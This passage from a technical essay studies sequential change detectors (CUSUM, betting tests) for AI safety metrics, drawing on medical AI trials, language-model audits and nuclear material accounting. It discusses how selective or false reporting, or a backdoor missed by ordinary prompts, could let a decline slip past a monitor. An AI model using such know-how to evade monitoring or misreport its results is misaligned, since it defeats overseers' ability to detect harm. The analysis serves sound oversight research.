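Finally, the detector depends on the developer reporting true results. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that a real decline will raise an alarm. If a developer finds 25 failures for each report but publishes only 20, the gambler loses money on average, and her wealth looks just as it would if the model had never changed.

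## Trials on language models and clinical AI

Researchers have tried sequential detectors on medical AI and on language models. In most of these trials they caused the change themselves, for instance by filtering the input images or retraining the model. This let them measure how long detection took, because they knew when the change began, but such changes may be larger or more sudden than those in actual use. Three trials used changes that nobody had staged. One involved predictions of nausea after surgery, another a program that drafts medical notes, and the third false statements in language models' answers.

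### Daily performance of medical AI

A team led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration tested ordinary two-sided CUSUM charts on daily performance figures (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*). One of these figures was the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

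The first simulation used daily values from a normal distribution whose mean fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second produced the same fall in the AUC of a small neural network by changing its artificial input data. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs, in days.

| *k* | *h* | Delay, normal data | Time between false alarms, normal data | Delay, AUC | Time between false alarms, AUC |
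|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 26.5 | 404 | 25.7 | 468 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 37.2 | 1,251 | 39.4 | 474 |
| 1 | 4 | 184 | 8,197 | 160 | 1,038 |
| 1 | 5 | 424 | 62,519 | 387 | 9,935 |

The delays for the AUC are close to those for normal data, but in three of the four rows false alarms are 2.6 to 8 times as frequent. An AUC can't exceed 1, so its daily values probably have a longer tail on the low side, which would cause extra alarms. Errors in the estimated baseline might explain why raising *h* from 4 to 5 made almost no difference at *k* = 0.6, which skew alone doesn't explain.

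All these charts also use a larger *k* than they need. The usual rule sets *k* to half the shift, and the mean fell by 0.6 standard deviations, which gives *k* = 0.3. With that *k* and the same false-alarm rate as a chart with *k* = 0.6 and *h* = 5, Siegmund's formula gives a delay of about 28 days instead of 38. The delays at *k* = 1 are very long because *k* is then larger than the shift itself.

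The team also tested a prize-winning program for detecting breast cancer on the scans of 12,800 patients without cancer. The program read 100 exams a day for 60 days, then another 60 days of exams that the researchers had passed through a noise filter. On the filtered exams, its specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears, rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, or about 1.6 standard deviations. A chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 detected the change after 4.1 days on average, with about 990 days between false alarms. Higher specificity is better on its own, but a program that flags fewer scans may also miss more cancers. The dataset had too few cancers for Prathapan and colleagues to monitor that.

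### Monitoring predicted probabilities

Many medical programs output a probability, which is useful only if it is calibrated: of the patients given a 30% risk, about 30% should fall ill. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, designed a CUSUM chart that detects a loss of calibration. It extends the surgical chart of Steiner and colleagues, which gave every patient a separate baseline. Here the baseline is the model's own prediction *p*, and the chart tests it against a probability with odds of

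δ × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^γ.

With δ = 2 and γ = 1, the chart tests for a doubling of the odds, as the surgical chart did. With δ = 1 and γ = ½, it tests for overconfidence. For example, given a prediction of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, it tests whether 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, fits the outcomes better.

The alarm limit changes at every step. A computer simulates thousands of charts on the assumption that the predictions are right and discards those that have already raised an alarm. It then sets the limit so that a fixed share of the rest would cross it. This keeps the risk of a false alarm at each step roughly constant even if the number or difficulty of cases changes. That would also be useful for safety reports of unequal size.

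In simulations with a risk of 0.5% per step, calibrated predictions led to a false alarm every 205 to 234 steps on average, close to the intended 200. When the true odds were twice the predicted odds, the chart raised an alarm after an average of 37 steps with one prediction per step and 20 with three.

Franck and colleagues also ran the chart on a classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals in small photographs. They left all aeroplanes and birds out of its training data. The chart gave no alarm during 8,000 images of other objects, then raised one after 47 images of aeroplanes and birds. This was a single run with an abrupt change, so it is weak evidence about the average detection delay. In a companion run that included every kind of object from the start, the chart gave no alarm during 10,000 images, but the researchers had calibrated the classifier on those same images.

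### When a prediction changes the outcome

A medical model can affect the outcomes used to judge it. If it correctly predicts that a patient will become ill, a doctor may treat the patient in time to prevent the illness, which makes the prediction look wrong. Statisticians call this performativity.

Untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risks, which complicates an analysis of them alone. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that the analyst can still use their results by comparing patients with the same predicted risk. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 40% risk and doctors treat 80 of them. If the doctors based their decisions only on the prediction, about eight of the other 20 should fall ill. If they also used information that the analyst doesn't have, the comparison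 is biased, but a constant bias cancels out when she compares results over time, just as a fixed judge's strictness does.

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues made the model's predictions worse mainly for high-risk patients. The more the doctors trusted the model, the longer the CUSUM chart took to detect the decline, because the doctors treated most of the patients who would have revealed it. Another chart that gave extra weight to the few untreated high-risk patients never detected the decline when trust was high.

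The next test of the chart used real records from the University of California, San Francisco. The model, built on data from January 2018 to May 2019, predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. The next 200 patients served as the baseline, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020.

Feng and colleagues suggest several causes for the decline, including new rules for anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of patients during the pandemic. Nobody knows when the decline began, so the detection delay can't be calculated. The researchers set the risk of a false alarm at 20% for the whole period, so a single alarm is fairly weak evidence. When they kept retraining the model and monitored it from October 2020, the chart gave no alarm.

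Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, simulated a model that predicts whether patients will be readmitted to hospital, and made its predictions worse from time 500. They compared six CUSUM charts that adjusted for doctors' reactions to the predictions with a naive chart that ignored them. The naive chart detected the decline fastest when it affected all patients, but partly because doctors' reactions had already lowered the measured performance before the decline began. In other cases it was among the slowest. The most powerful adjusted charts were those that checked for overconfident predictions in each group of patients. Randomly assigning treatments, which removes the bias from doctors' reactions by design, made detection faster in some cases and slower in others.

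A chatbot with a safety filter has a similar problem. If the filter blocks the conversations it rates most dangerous, the remaining failures come from those it rated safe. A change in the filter can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

The trial closest to monitoring successive releases used a betting test instead of CUSUM. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to both the old and the new version of a model and score the two answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained on the earlier answers, bets on how the two scores will differ. If φ is the network's output, each prompt multiplies the gambler's money by

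(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / *e*^ε,

where ε is the amount of change that the auditor is willing to tolerate. The test raises an alarm when one dollar has grown to 20, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5% however long it runs. Unlike an e-detector, it has a single starting point, because the auditor knows when the new version arrived.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, by training them further, and saved ten stages of each altered model. When set to tolerate no change, the test detected even the stages of Llama 3 closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using at most 2,000 prompts. Stages that differed more took fewer prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same unaltered model, false alarms stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. Each model had only 24 such runs, so this result means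 at most one false alarm per model. The test's mathematical guarantee is therefore better evidence of a low false alarm rate than the experiment.

The researchers also trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and mathematics, and toxicity rose in all five cases. With a small tolerance, the test detected all five changes in every run of 4,000 prompts. The most toxic of the five models was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 deliberately trained to refuse less.

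These prompt counts are lower than the average of 6,900 that a Bernoulli CUSUM needs to detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%. But the figures are hard to compare, because a toxicity score carries more information than a pass or a failure, and removing a model's safety training is a large change. The test also needs both versions' answers to the same prompts, so an outsider could run it only while the developer kept the old version available. It would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, because ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger.

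### A real update to a medical scribe

Analysts often have only a small sample of output from an old model that is no longer available. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed for this case. It needs a baseline sample, and 30 items were enough in the paper's tests.

After each new item, the detector estimates when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to distinguish items before that date from those after it. It then bets that the next item will resemble the later ones. The profit depends on how much higher the classifier scores that item than the baseline sample, and profits accumulate by the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose a metric in advance. In one version, a language model reads the items and suggests yes-or-no questions whose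 answers seem to be changing.

In two staged tests, the researchers changed the mix of items:

- The share of restaurant reviews that mention the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%.
- The share of bird photographs showing a yellow bill rose from 17% to 64%, and in a separate test the share showing a white crown rose from 30% to 95%.

The detectors that chose their own questions were fastest or tied for fastest in every test. Detectors with a fixed metric were usually slower, including one that the researchers had set to track the correct topic in the restaurant reviews. In simulations on unchanged data with a baseline of 30, false alarms were at least as rare as intended, although the mathematical guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large baseline.

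The real change involved an AI scribe, a program that drafts a doctor's notes, in a San Francisco rheumatology department. The vendor updated its model on 25 February 2026 without saying what had changed. Zhou and colleagues compared the doctors' edits on 300 drafts from the 60 days before the update with those on 190 drafts from the 60 days after. The learning detectors were again much faster than the fixed ones. Their questions also revealed that the share of notes with unneeded content, or with edits to remove it, fell from 79% to 60%.

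This is good evidence that a sequential detector can notice a real model update, although the update was again an improvement. It is weaker evidence about detection delays in practice, because the researchers built each test series by drawing notes from the two periods, which removes any gradual trend or dependence between neighbouring notes. They also didn't measure false alarms on the scribe data.

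### Decline within one conversation

A model can also become less reliable during a single conversation, even though its weights stay the same. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this with 100-turn conversations in which a model had to keep track of, for example, a budget or the stock in several warehouses. A program calculated the correct answer at every turn. Three fairly small models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each had 30 conversations, 12 with constant difficulty and 18 in which the difficulty changed on a schedule.

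When the models saw the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even if the questions never became harder. The conversations of constant difficulty, which were meant to show how often false alarms occur, therefore gave the detectors no stable baseline. In most set-ups, no alarm limit on accuracy could keep false alarms below 5%.

Şenol then replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, which removed the early collapse and left only the scheduled changes. CUSUM charts of the average accuracy over 20 turns still detected only 6 of 18 changes in Llama and 1 of 18 in Gemma within 33 turns. The monitor's design partly explains this, because it needed 20 turns to form an average and then ignored the next 20 averages. It therefore couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34.

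After seeing these results, Şenol tried a CUSUM chart that used the individual answers and took the first 30 turns as its baseline. It detected 14 of the 18 changes in Llama and 15 in Gemma. Its limit came from GPT-4o-mini, however, and the chart produced false alarms in 3 of the 12 Llama conversations without a scheduled change.

One conversation also contains little data. At an accuracy of 80%, the average of 20 answers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A single test at the 5% level therefore has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 24 points. In simulations of the detectors, which test repeatedly, the drop had to be about 50 points to be detected that reliably. The scheduled changes were 10 to 30 points. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10.

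Deployed systems also usually can't measure their accuracy, because nobody supplies the correct answers. Şenol therefore tested substitutes, such as whether a model's reasoning contradicts itself and whether its repeated answers resemble each other. These gave poor warning. While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity of its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that no longer tracks the budget correctly can keep giving the same wrong answer.

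Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, looked for changes within a single answer. The data were 2,700 answers in which people had marked hallucinations (statements the model made up), and 943 of them contained at least one. The detectors processed each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and were meant to raise an alarm soon after the first hallucination began.

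With an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, a CUSUM based on a neural network took 11.5 tokens on average to detect a hallucination, compared with 30.8 for a simple classifier that judged each token separately. But these averages include only the hallucinations that each detector caught, which were 24% for the CUSUM and 31% for the simple classifier. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate was also high for practical use, at roughly one per answer, since answers averaged about 120 tokens.

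Better measurements shortened the detection delay more than accumulating evidence did. A better classifier, still judging one token at a time, cut the delay from 30.8 to 17.9 tokens, and turning its scores into a CUSUM cut it by another 4.5 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed a normal distribution for all 33 measured features took about 41 tokens, longer than the simple classifier. The same may be true of safety metrics, in which case an analyst with a noisy judge would gain more from improving the judge than from refining the chart.

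### The case for process control

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, the statistician Yao Xie (2026) argues that developers should monitor deployed language models much as factories monitor production. A test before release shows only how a model behaves at that time, and the model, its users, its tools and the documents it retrieves may all change afterwards. Xie proposes scoring each interaction for a property such as safety or accuracy, estimating how the scores normally behave, and running a change detector on the series. An alarm could lead developers to audit the model, call for human review, recalibrate or suspend a feature. They might also have to withdraw any earlier guarantee about the model's error rate until it had been re-established under the new conditions.

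The paper is a proposal with no experiment. Xie recognises that interactions depend on each other, because users respond to earlier answers, and that an alarm rule must allow for this. Xie also cites work on control charts for groups of AI agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn or face people who adapt to them.

None of these studies applies CUSUM to the safety figures that a frontier developer publishes. Their detectors worked on individual answers, notes or patients, or on daily averages. Their baselines contained at least 30 observations, while Anthropic's recent system cards would provide only five. A developer could run such a trial on its own records now, but outsiders would need several more years of comparable reports.

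## Nuclear material accounting as a precedent

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for running a CUSUM on figures that the monitored party supplies. A nuclear plant's operator keeps accounts of its own plutonium. Because every measurement has some error, if someone removed a little plutonium at a time, the losses might stay within that error.

In the early 1980s, safeguards researchers began applying CUSUM to these accounts under the name Page's test. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compared it with Wald's sequential test on simulated accounts. Annibal (1990), in *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy*, noted that the field had not yet adopted a standard technique. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* documents the test's use in the laboratory's current accounting software.

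### The material balance

At a reactor, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can mostly count fuel rods and assemblies, as *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) explains. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium, which leaves nothing to count. The operator instead measures volumes and concentrations, and draws up a material balance for each period:

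MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts the week with 451 kg of plutonium, receives 251 kg, ships 251 kg and finds 447 kg at the end. Its MUF is 4 kg. Either 4 kg has gone missing or the measurements are slightly wrong.

These quantities match a model plant that *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) uses to compare tests. The plant processes 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. Each stock measurement has a standard error (SE) of 2.1 kg. The measurement of incoming material can also be off by about 1% in the same direction every time, which adds an error of 2.5 kg a week. With some smaller errors, these give the weekly MUF an SE of 4.0 kg.

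The IAEA measures losses against the significant quantity, the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. According to *Nu Tools* (2021), it is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for highly enriched uranium. Jaech's *Control Charts for MUF's* describes the common practice of treating material unaccounted for (MUF) as significant if it exceeds twice its standard error. In the model plant, twice the standard error is 8 kg, so the test would miss the loss of one significant quantity in a week about half the time.

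US rules are much stricter. They require a reprocessing plant to detect a loss of 2 kg within three days with 95% probability, according to *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems* (Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin, 2012). Doing so with a 5% false-alarm rate would take a standard error of about 0.6 kg.

Safeguards specialists distinguish abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a large amount of material in one period, from protracted diversion, in which someone takes small amounts over many periods. Removing 8 kg evenly over the model plant's 40-week working year would raise each weekly MUF by just 0.2 kg, or 0.05 SE.

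### Balances while the plant is running

Near-real-time accounting measures the plutonium in a plant while it is running, because the operator can't stop the plant and clean it out every few days to take stock. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) reports the results of a workshop that studied the method from 1980 to 1982. In the workshop's model plant, about 25 tanks held some 95% of the plutonium, and the operator already had suitable ways of measuring them. The workshop assumed that the other 30 kg or so, in columns and pipes, stayed constant or varied by at most 10%.

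Frequent balances are not independent, because one period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock. If the operator measures that stock 2 kg too high, the first MUF comes out 2 kg too low and the second 2 kg too high. Such errors make neighbouring balances negatively correlated. An instrument that always reads high makes them positively correlated, because it pushes every MUF in the same direction.

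In the model plant of Avenhaus and colleagues, the shared stock measurement contributes −4.48 to the covariance between neighbouring weeks and the lasting instrument errors contribute 6.61, for a total of 2.14 after rounding. The variance is 16.02, so the correlation is 0.13. Weeks further apart share only the instrument errors, and their correlation is 0.41.

The lasting errors matter most in the total of the balances, where the intermediate stocks cancel but the instrument errors accumulate. Over 60 weeks, the standard error of the total is 154 kg, or about 19 significant quantities. If the operator recalibrated the instruments every week, so that each week's error was independent, the standard error would be 20.8 kg.

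### Turning the balances into independent residuals

Before applying Page's test, the analyst usually predicts each balance from all the earlier ones and keeps only the difference:

residualₙ = MUFₙ − E(MUFₙ | MUF₁, …, MUFₙ₋₁).

Suppose the model plant has a MUF of 4 kg in the first week and 3 kg in the second. The prediction for the second week is 0.133 × 4, or about 0.5 kg, which leaves a residual of 2.5 kg. Dividing by the residual's SE of 3.97 kg gives a *z* of 0.62, which goes into an ordinary CUSUM.

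For later weeks the analyst needs the whole covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of every balance and the covariance of every pair. Sandia National Laboratories describe a shortcut that calculates all the standardised residuals together. A computer factors the matrix as Σ = *CC*ᵀ, where *C* has only zeros above its diagonal, and multiplies the series of balances by the inverse of *C*. If the errors are normal, Σ is right and no material is missing, the results are independent and each has a variance of 1.

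In the earlier examples with positive autocorrelation, the residuals lost much of a lasting shift. The shared stock measurements have the opposite effect. The prediction corrects for the error in the opening stock, so the residuals become less noisy, and part of any missing material carries forward from one residual to the next. Once the instrument errors in the model plant are well known, the SE of a residual falls to about 2.5 kg, and a lasting loss of 1 kg a week raises each residual by about 3.7 kg.

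However, the analyst can learn the instrument errors only from weeks without a loss. If someone has been taking 0.83 kg a week since the first balance, the accounts look the same as if the input instrument read 0.33% too high, which is well within its usual error of 1%. The prediction gradually comes to include the loss, so the residuals return towards zero.

### Which tests detected which losses

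Avenhaus and colleagues compared several tests over 60 weekly balances. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The table gives the percentage of losses detected by the end. The "best possible" test is designed with knowledge of exactly when the loss occurred, so inspectors could not use it in practice. The cumulative test checks the running total of the balances every week.

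| Loss | Best possible | Cumulative balance | Page's test on balances | Page's test on residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kg, weeks 11–50 | 92.1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 54.7 |
| 50 kg, weeks 11–50 | 99.9 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 95.7 |
| 50 kg, weeks 20–25 and 45–50 | 99.9 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 99.9 |
| 50 kg, weeks 1–40 | 99.9 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 99.8 |
| 50 kg, all 60 weeks | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| 500 kg, all 60 weeks | 94.5 | 90.3 | 94.4 | 26.4 |

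Page's test on residuals was far better at detecting losses that started or stopped during the 60 weeks than losses that stayed constant throughout. It detected a constant loss of 50 kg hardly more often than it would have given a false alarm, and even the best possible test had only a 9% chance of detecting that loss.

The result for weeks 1–40 looks better than it is because Page's test caught almost every such loss, but on average only in week 49 or 50, after the loss had ended. This version of the test responds to changes in both directions, and the end of the loss triggered the alarm. When the loss ran from week 21 to week 60, the alarm came on average in week 31 or 32.

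The workshop's comparison included Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which restarted whenever its result was that no material was missing. The next table shows a loss of about 30 kg starting at the eleventh of 35 daily balances, again with about a 5% risk of a false alarm. The alarm limit for Page's test varied over time. The last column is for a test that adds up standardised residuals. The rows with large flow errors are for the case where measurements of material entering and leaving were about five times less accurate.

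| Duration of loss, flow errors | Total after 35 days | Running total | Wald's test | Page's test | Summed residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days, small | 52 | 98 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 days, small | 52 | 81 | 27 | 91 | 100 |
| 5 days, large | 9 | 6 | 42 | 8 | 98 |
| 10 days, large | 9 | 5 | 18 | 5 | 87 |

With small errors, Page's test detected the slower loss more than three times as often as Wald's. With large errors, Wald's test did better, but neither was reliable. Both tests used the original balances, whereas a test on summed residuals still detected at least 87% of losses. Avenhaus and colleagues found that Page's test on residuals did slightly better than a similar test on summed residuals in most cases. Removing the known correlations first therefore matters more than which of these sequential tests is used.

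Detection also depended on when the loss began. When flow errors were large and the loss began with the first balance, a one-sided version of the summed-residual test detected only 23% of the five-day losses and 10% of the ten-day ones. The two-sided version in the table detected at least 99%, again because it could react when the loss stopped.

### The dispute over frequency

In 1981, Avenhaus and Jaech argued that the more frequent balances used in near-real-time accounting do not necessarily catch more diversion when the losses are slow. They fixed the false-alarm rate and the total amount stolen, and let the thief choose how to spread the theft over the periods. Under these conditions, the test with the highest guaranteed chance of detection uses only the overall balance across all the periods.

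The overall balance contains the whole loss however the thief spreads it. By using that test, the inspector is sure of a detection probability of

Φ(*M*/σ − 1.645),

where *M* is the total loss, σ is the SE of the overall balance, Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below the given value, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate. There is also one way of spreading the loss against which no other test does better, so the inspector can't guarantee more and the thief can't force the probability lower. In this worst-case pattern, the thief takes from each period in proportion to the covariance between that period's balance and the total. In the model plant, that means taking almost the same amount every week.

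Over the 60 weeks, σ is 154 kg, so the guaranteed chance of detecting a 50 kg loss is 9%. The chance reaches 95% only when the loss is about 508 kg, which is more than 60 significant quantities. Weekly recalibration would cut σ to 20.8 kg and raise the chance of detecting a 50 kg loss to 78%, an improvement that no change of test could achieve against the worst-case pattern.

In a smaller example from Avenhaus and colleagues, checking more often lowers the chance of detecting a loss spread over time. Suppose someone takes 19.9 kg from the model plant over two weeks, half in each. A single test of the two-week total detects this 95% of the time, compared with 94% for testing the running total after each week and 88% for testing each residual separately. If the whole amount goes missing in the second week, the separate tests detect it 99.9% of the time.

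Gupta reports a larger effect for 30 kg taken over 40 to 200 days. Drawing up a balance every ten days instead of every day raised the detection probability from about 25% to 78%. For losses spread over 30 days or less, the detection probability was above 95%.

The theorem does not account for speed of detection, because the inspector makes no decision until the last balance. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* describes a conflict between two aims of safeguards, since no test can be both the most sensitive and the most timely.

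Waiting for the total also works less well if the inspector doesn't know when the loss will begin. A yearly test that would detect a loss 95% of the time has a 50% chance of detecting one half as large. If the loss is split equally between two years, the two tests together detect it 75% of the time. Burr and colleagues also give 75% for twelve consecutive losses with an unknown starting date. In the same case, Page's test had a 79% chance of detection, and a scan test, which searches the residuals for a suspicious stretch, had a 94% chance.

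### Two Page's tests side by side

In the 1980s, B. Jones answered Avenhaus and Jaech's objection by proposing to run two Page's tests on the same series. One test, with a large reference value *k* and a low limit *h*, is meant to detect abrupt losses, and the other, with a small *k* and a high *h*, is meant to detect protracted ones. According to Sandia National Laboratories, analysts may still use such a pair.

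If residuals are independent, a slow chart with *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 8 and a fast one with *k* = 1.5 and *h* = 1.6 each have an in-control average run length of roughly 740 periods. If both totals are at zero and a loss of 4 SE occurs in a single period, the fast chart has about an 80% chance of raising an alarm in that period, while the slow chart would need a residual of 8.25 SE to do so. The slow chart detects a lasting shift of 0.25 SE after 84 periods on average, and the fast chart after about 300.

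Running both charts at most doubles the false-alarm rate. The analyst can restore the single-chart rate by raising the slow chart's limit by about 1.4 and the fast chart's by about 0.2. The slow chart then detects a shift of 0.5 SE after about 35 periods instead of 29.

This makes abrupt losses much easier to catch and only slightly reduces sensitivity to slow ones. Burr and colleagues accept that the theorem still limits what any test can guarantee against a loss spread over the whole period.

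Spreading a loss over many parts of a plant causes the same difficulty as spreading it over time. Burr and colleagues simulated a plant with seven tanks and combined Page's tests on 19 series of data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in 30 days. For a large loss from one tank, the combined tests had an 85% chance of detection, and a method that used only three material balances had a 50% chance. For a very large loss spread over all the tanks, the combined tests had a 32% chance and the three-balance method had a 95% chance.

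### Why safeguards assume the worst case

Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, treats safeguards as a game between an inspector and an operator. An operator who wanted to divert material would try to do it in the way least likely to be detected. Avenhaus stresses that this is an assumption needed for the analysis, not an accusation.

Critics objected that nobody knows the payoffs in such a game, including what an undetected diversion would be worth to the operator. Avenhaus responded by fixing the false-alarm rate first. The inspector then tries to maximise the probability of detection and the operator tries to minimise it, so the choice of test no longer depends on the payoffs.

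The worst case depends on the test. In *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA*, a paper on a program for near-real-time accounting, Beedgen (1987) considers a test that checks the running total at every balance. It is weakest against a loss that occurs entirely in the last period, because by then the limit has to allow for the accumulated error of all the earlier balances. It would detect a 30 kg loss in the last of 23 periods only about 11% of the time. Beedgen therefore recommends combining it with tests that have different weaknesses.

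The worst case may be too pessimistic for AI safety metrics, because a decline that nobody planned is unlikely to follow the least detectable pattern. A decline that begins with a particular release, after a long run of stable reports, resembles the losses that Page's test on residuals detected well. But if the metric was already getting worse when publication began, there is no period without a decline from which to estimate the measurement errors, which was also the problem in the 60-week example.

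### How AI metrics differ

In material accounting, the baseline follows from physics. If nobody removes plutonium and every measurement is exact, the material balance is zero. No comparable law determines how often a model should comply with harmful requests, so the analyst must estimate the baseline from earlier reports, and even a small error in that estimate can cause many false alarms. Failure rates from different years also may not be comparable if the developer changes the prompts or the judge, whereas a kilogram means the same thing every year.

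Inspectors can also check the operator's figures themselves. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) lists counting, examining and directly measuring declared material among the IAEA's methods, along with seals, cameras and audits of plant records. Outsiders can rarely check a published AI safety metric in this way.

In their statistical studies, Avenhaus and colleagues assumed that the operator had not falsified the data, and pointed out that real safeguards would have to verify this separately. Their results show how well Page's test finds missing material in unfalsified but noisy accounts, not that it can detect false entries.

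A third advantage is that plant operators know a good deal about their measurement errors. They can calibrate their instruments and calculate Σ from the accuracy of each one. An error in Σ can cause false alarms. In a simulation by Beedgen without any loss, the input measurement had errors of 1%, but the program assumed 0.3%. Both Page's test and the cumulative test gave alarms, which stopped when Beedgen entered the correct figure. Even safeguards analysts can't assume they know Σ exactly, and *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) examines the effect of this uncertainty. Developers publish at most a margin of error for each metric, which leaves out the correlation between reports and usually any lasting error by the judge.

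Safeguards specialists have also agreed on how large a loss matters, and they can use this amount, the significant quantity, to choose *k* and *h*. AI safety has no similar agreement on how far a failure rate may rise before someone has to act, so an analyst who charts a safety metric has to decide for herself what size of shift to detect.

AI developers have an advantage over plant operators because they can retest a stored model to see whether the measurement has shifted. An operator can't remeasure plutonium that has left the plant. The model plant's accounts included no such check, so a constant loss looked the same as a badly calibrated instrument.

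## When the developer controls the reported figure

An outsider who charts an AI safety metric usually has only the developer's figure, whereas nuclear inspectors can take their own measurements. Suppose the true failure rate on the 2% metric rises to 2.5%. A CUSUM chart of the reported figures is a good tool if the developer publishes what it measured, unreliable if it picks the most favourable of several defensible results, and useless if it publishes a false number.

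### Truthful, selective and false figures

If the developer reports truthfully, the earlier calculations apply. With 1,000 prompts per report, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the chart raises an alarm after about nine reports.

Selection is harder to analyse because every published number is genuine. Suppose the developer runs the test three times and publishes the lowest failure rate. The lowest of three results is on average 0.85 standard errors below the true rate, so a model that fails 2% of the time appears to fail about 1.6% of the time. If the developer has always done this, the baseline is also about 1.6%. A true rise to 2.5% then looks like a rise to about 2.1%, and the chart detects it almost as quickly as it would with unselected figures.

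A CUSUM chart of the published rate fails if the developer starts selecting favorable results at the same time as the model starts to decline. The published rate then rises only from 2.0% to about 2.1%, and an alarm takes around 220 reports. If the selection starts while the model is stable, a chart that also tests for improvements would probably detect the unexplained drop after about 14 reports.

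A developer can also choose between accurate descriptions of the same result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a possible example, though it concerns the pace of research rather than a failure rate. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The evaluator METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In that version, Anthropic also called an overall factor above 2 plausible. The public statement was defensible, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

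If a developer publishes false figures that stay at the baseline, no setting of *k* and *h* will detect the decline, because the reports contain no trace of it. The only clue might be that invented figures vary too little. For twelve honest reports on fresh prompts, the squares of the *z* values add up to 12 on average, and to less than 3.6 in only about one series in a hundred. A low sum is weak evidence of falsification, though, because a developer that honestly reuses its prompts can halve the noise, as in an earlier example, which lowers the average sum to about 3.

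### Charting the difference from an independent measurement

An evaluator with access to the model can run the same test and chart the gap between the two results:

*d* = independent failure rate − reported failure rate.

If the reports are honest, both rates estimate the same true rate *p*, so *d* averages zero. When the two parties use separate random samples of prompts, their errors are independent and the variances add:

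SE(*d*) = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*(developer) + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*(evaluator)).

With 1,000 prompts each and *p* = 2%, the standard error of *d* is √(0.44² + 0.44²), or about 0.63 percentage points. Dividing *d* by this standard error gives a *z* value for an ordinary one-sided CUSUM.

If both parties test the same model version with the same settings and judge, this chart has a known baseline of zero, which a chart of the reports lacks. A real change in the model then moves both results equally and cancels out. The following table shows how the two charts respond.

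| What the developer does as the model gets worse | CUSUM on the reports | CUSUM on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reports truthfully | Rises | Stays near zero |
| Selects among defensible results | Depends on when selection began | Rises if the selection is strong enough |
| Publishes false figures at the baseline | Stays near zero | Rises |

A small bias can go undetected for years. According to the run-length table for *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a shift of 0.25 SE takes an average of 142 reports to detect. With 1,000 prompts on each side, that shift is about 0.16 points, so a developer that reports monthly could understate its failure rate by that much for an average of almost twelve years before an alarm. A bias of 0.5 SE, or 0.31 points, would last an average of 38 reports.

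Larger samples make smaller biases detectable. The delays below come from Siegmund's formula, and every row has the same in-control average run length (ARL) of about 930 reports.

| Developer's prompts | Evaluator's prompts | SE of the difference (points) | Delay, 0.1-point bias | Delay, 0.25-point bias | Delay, 0.5-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
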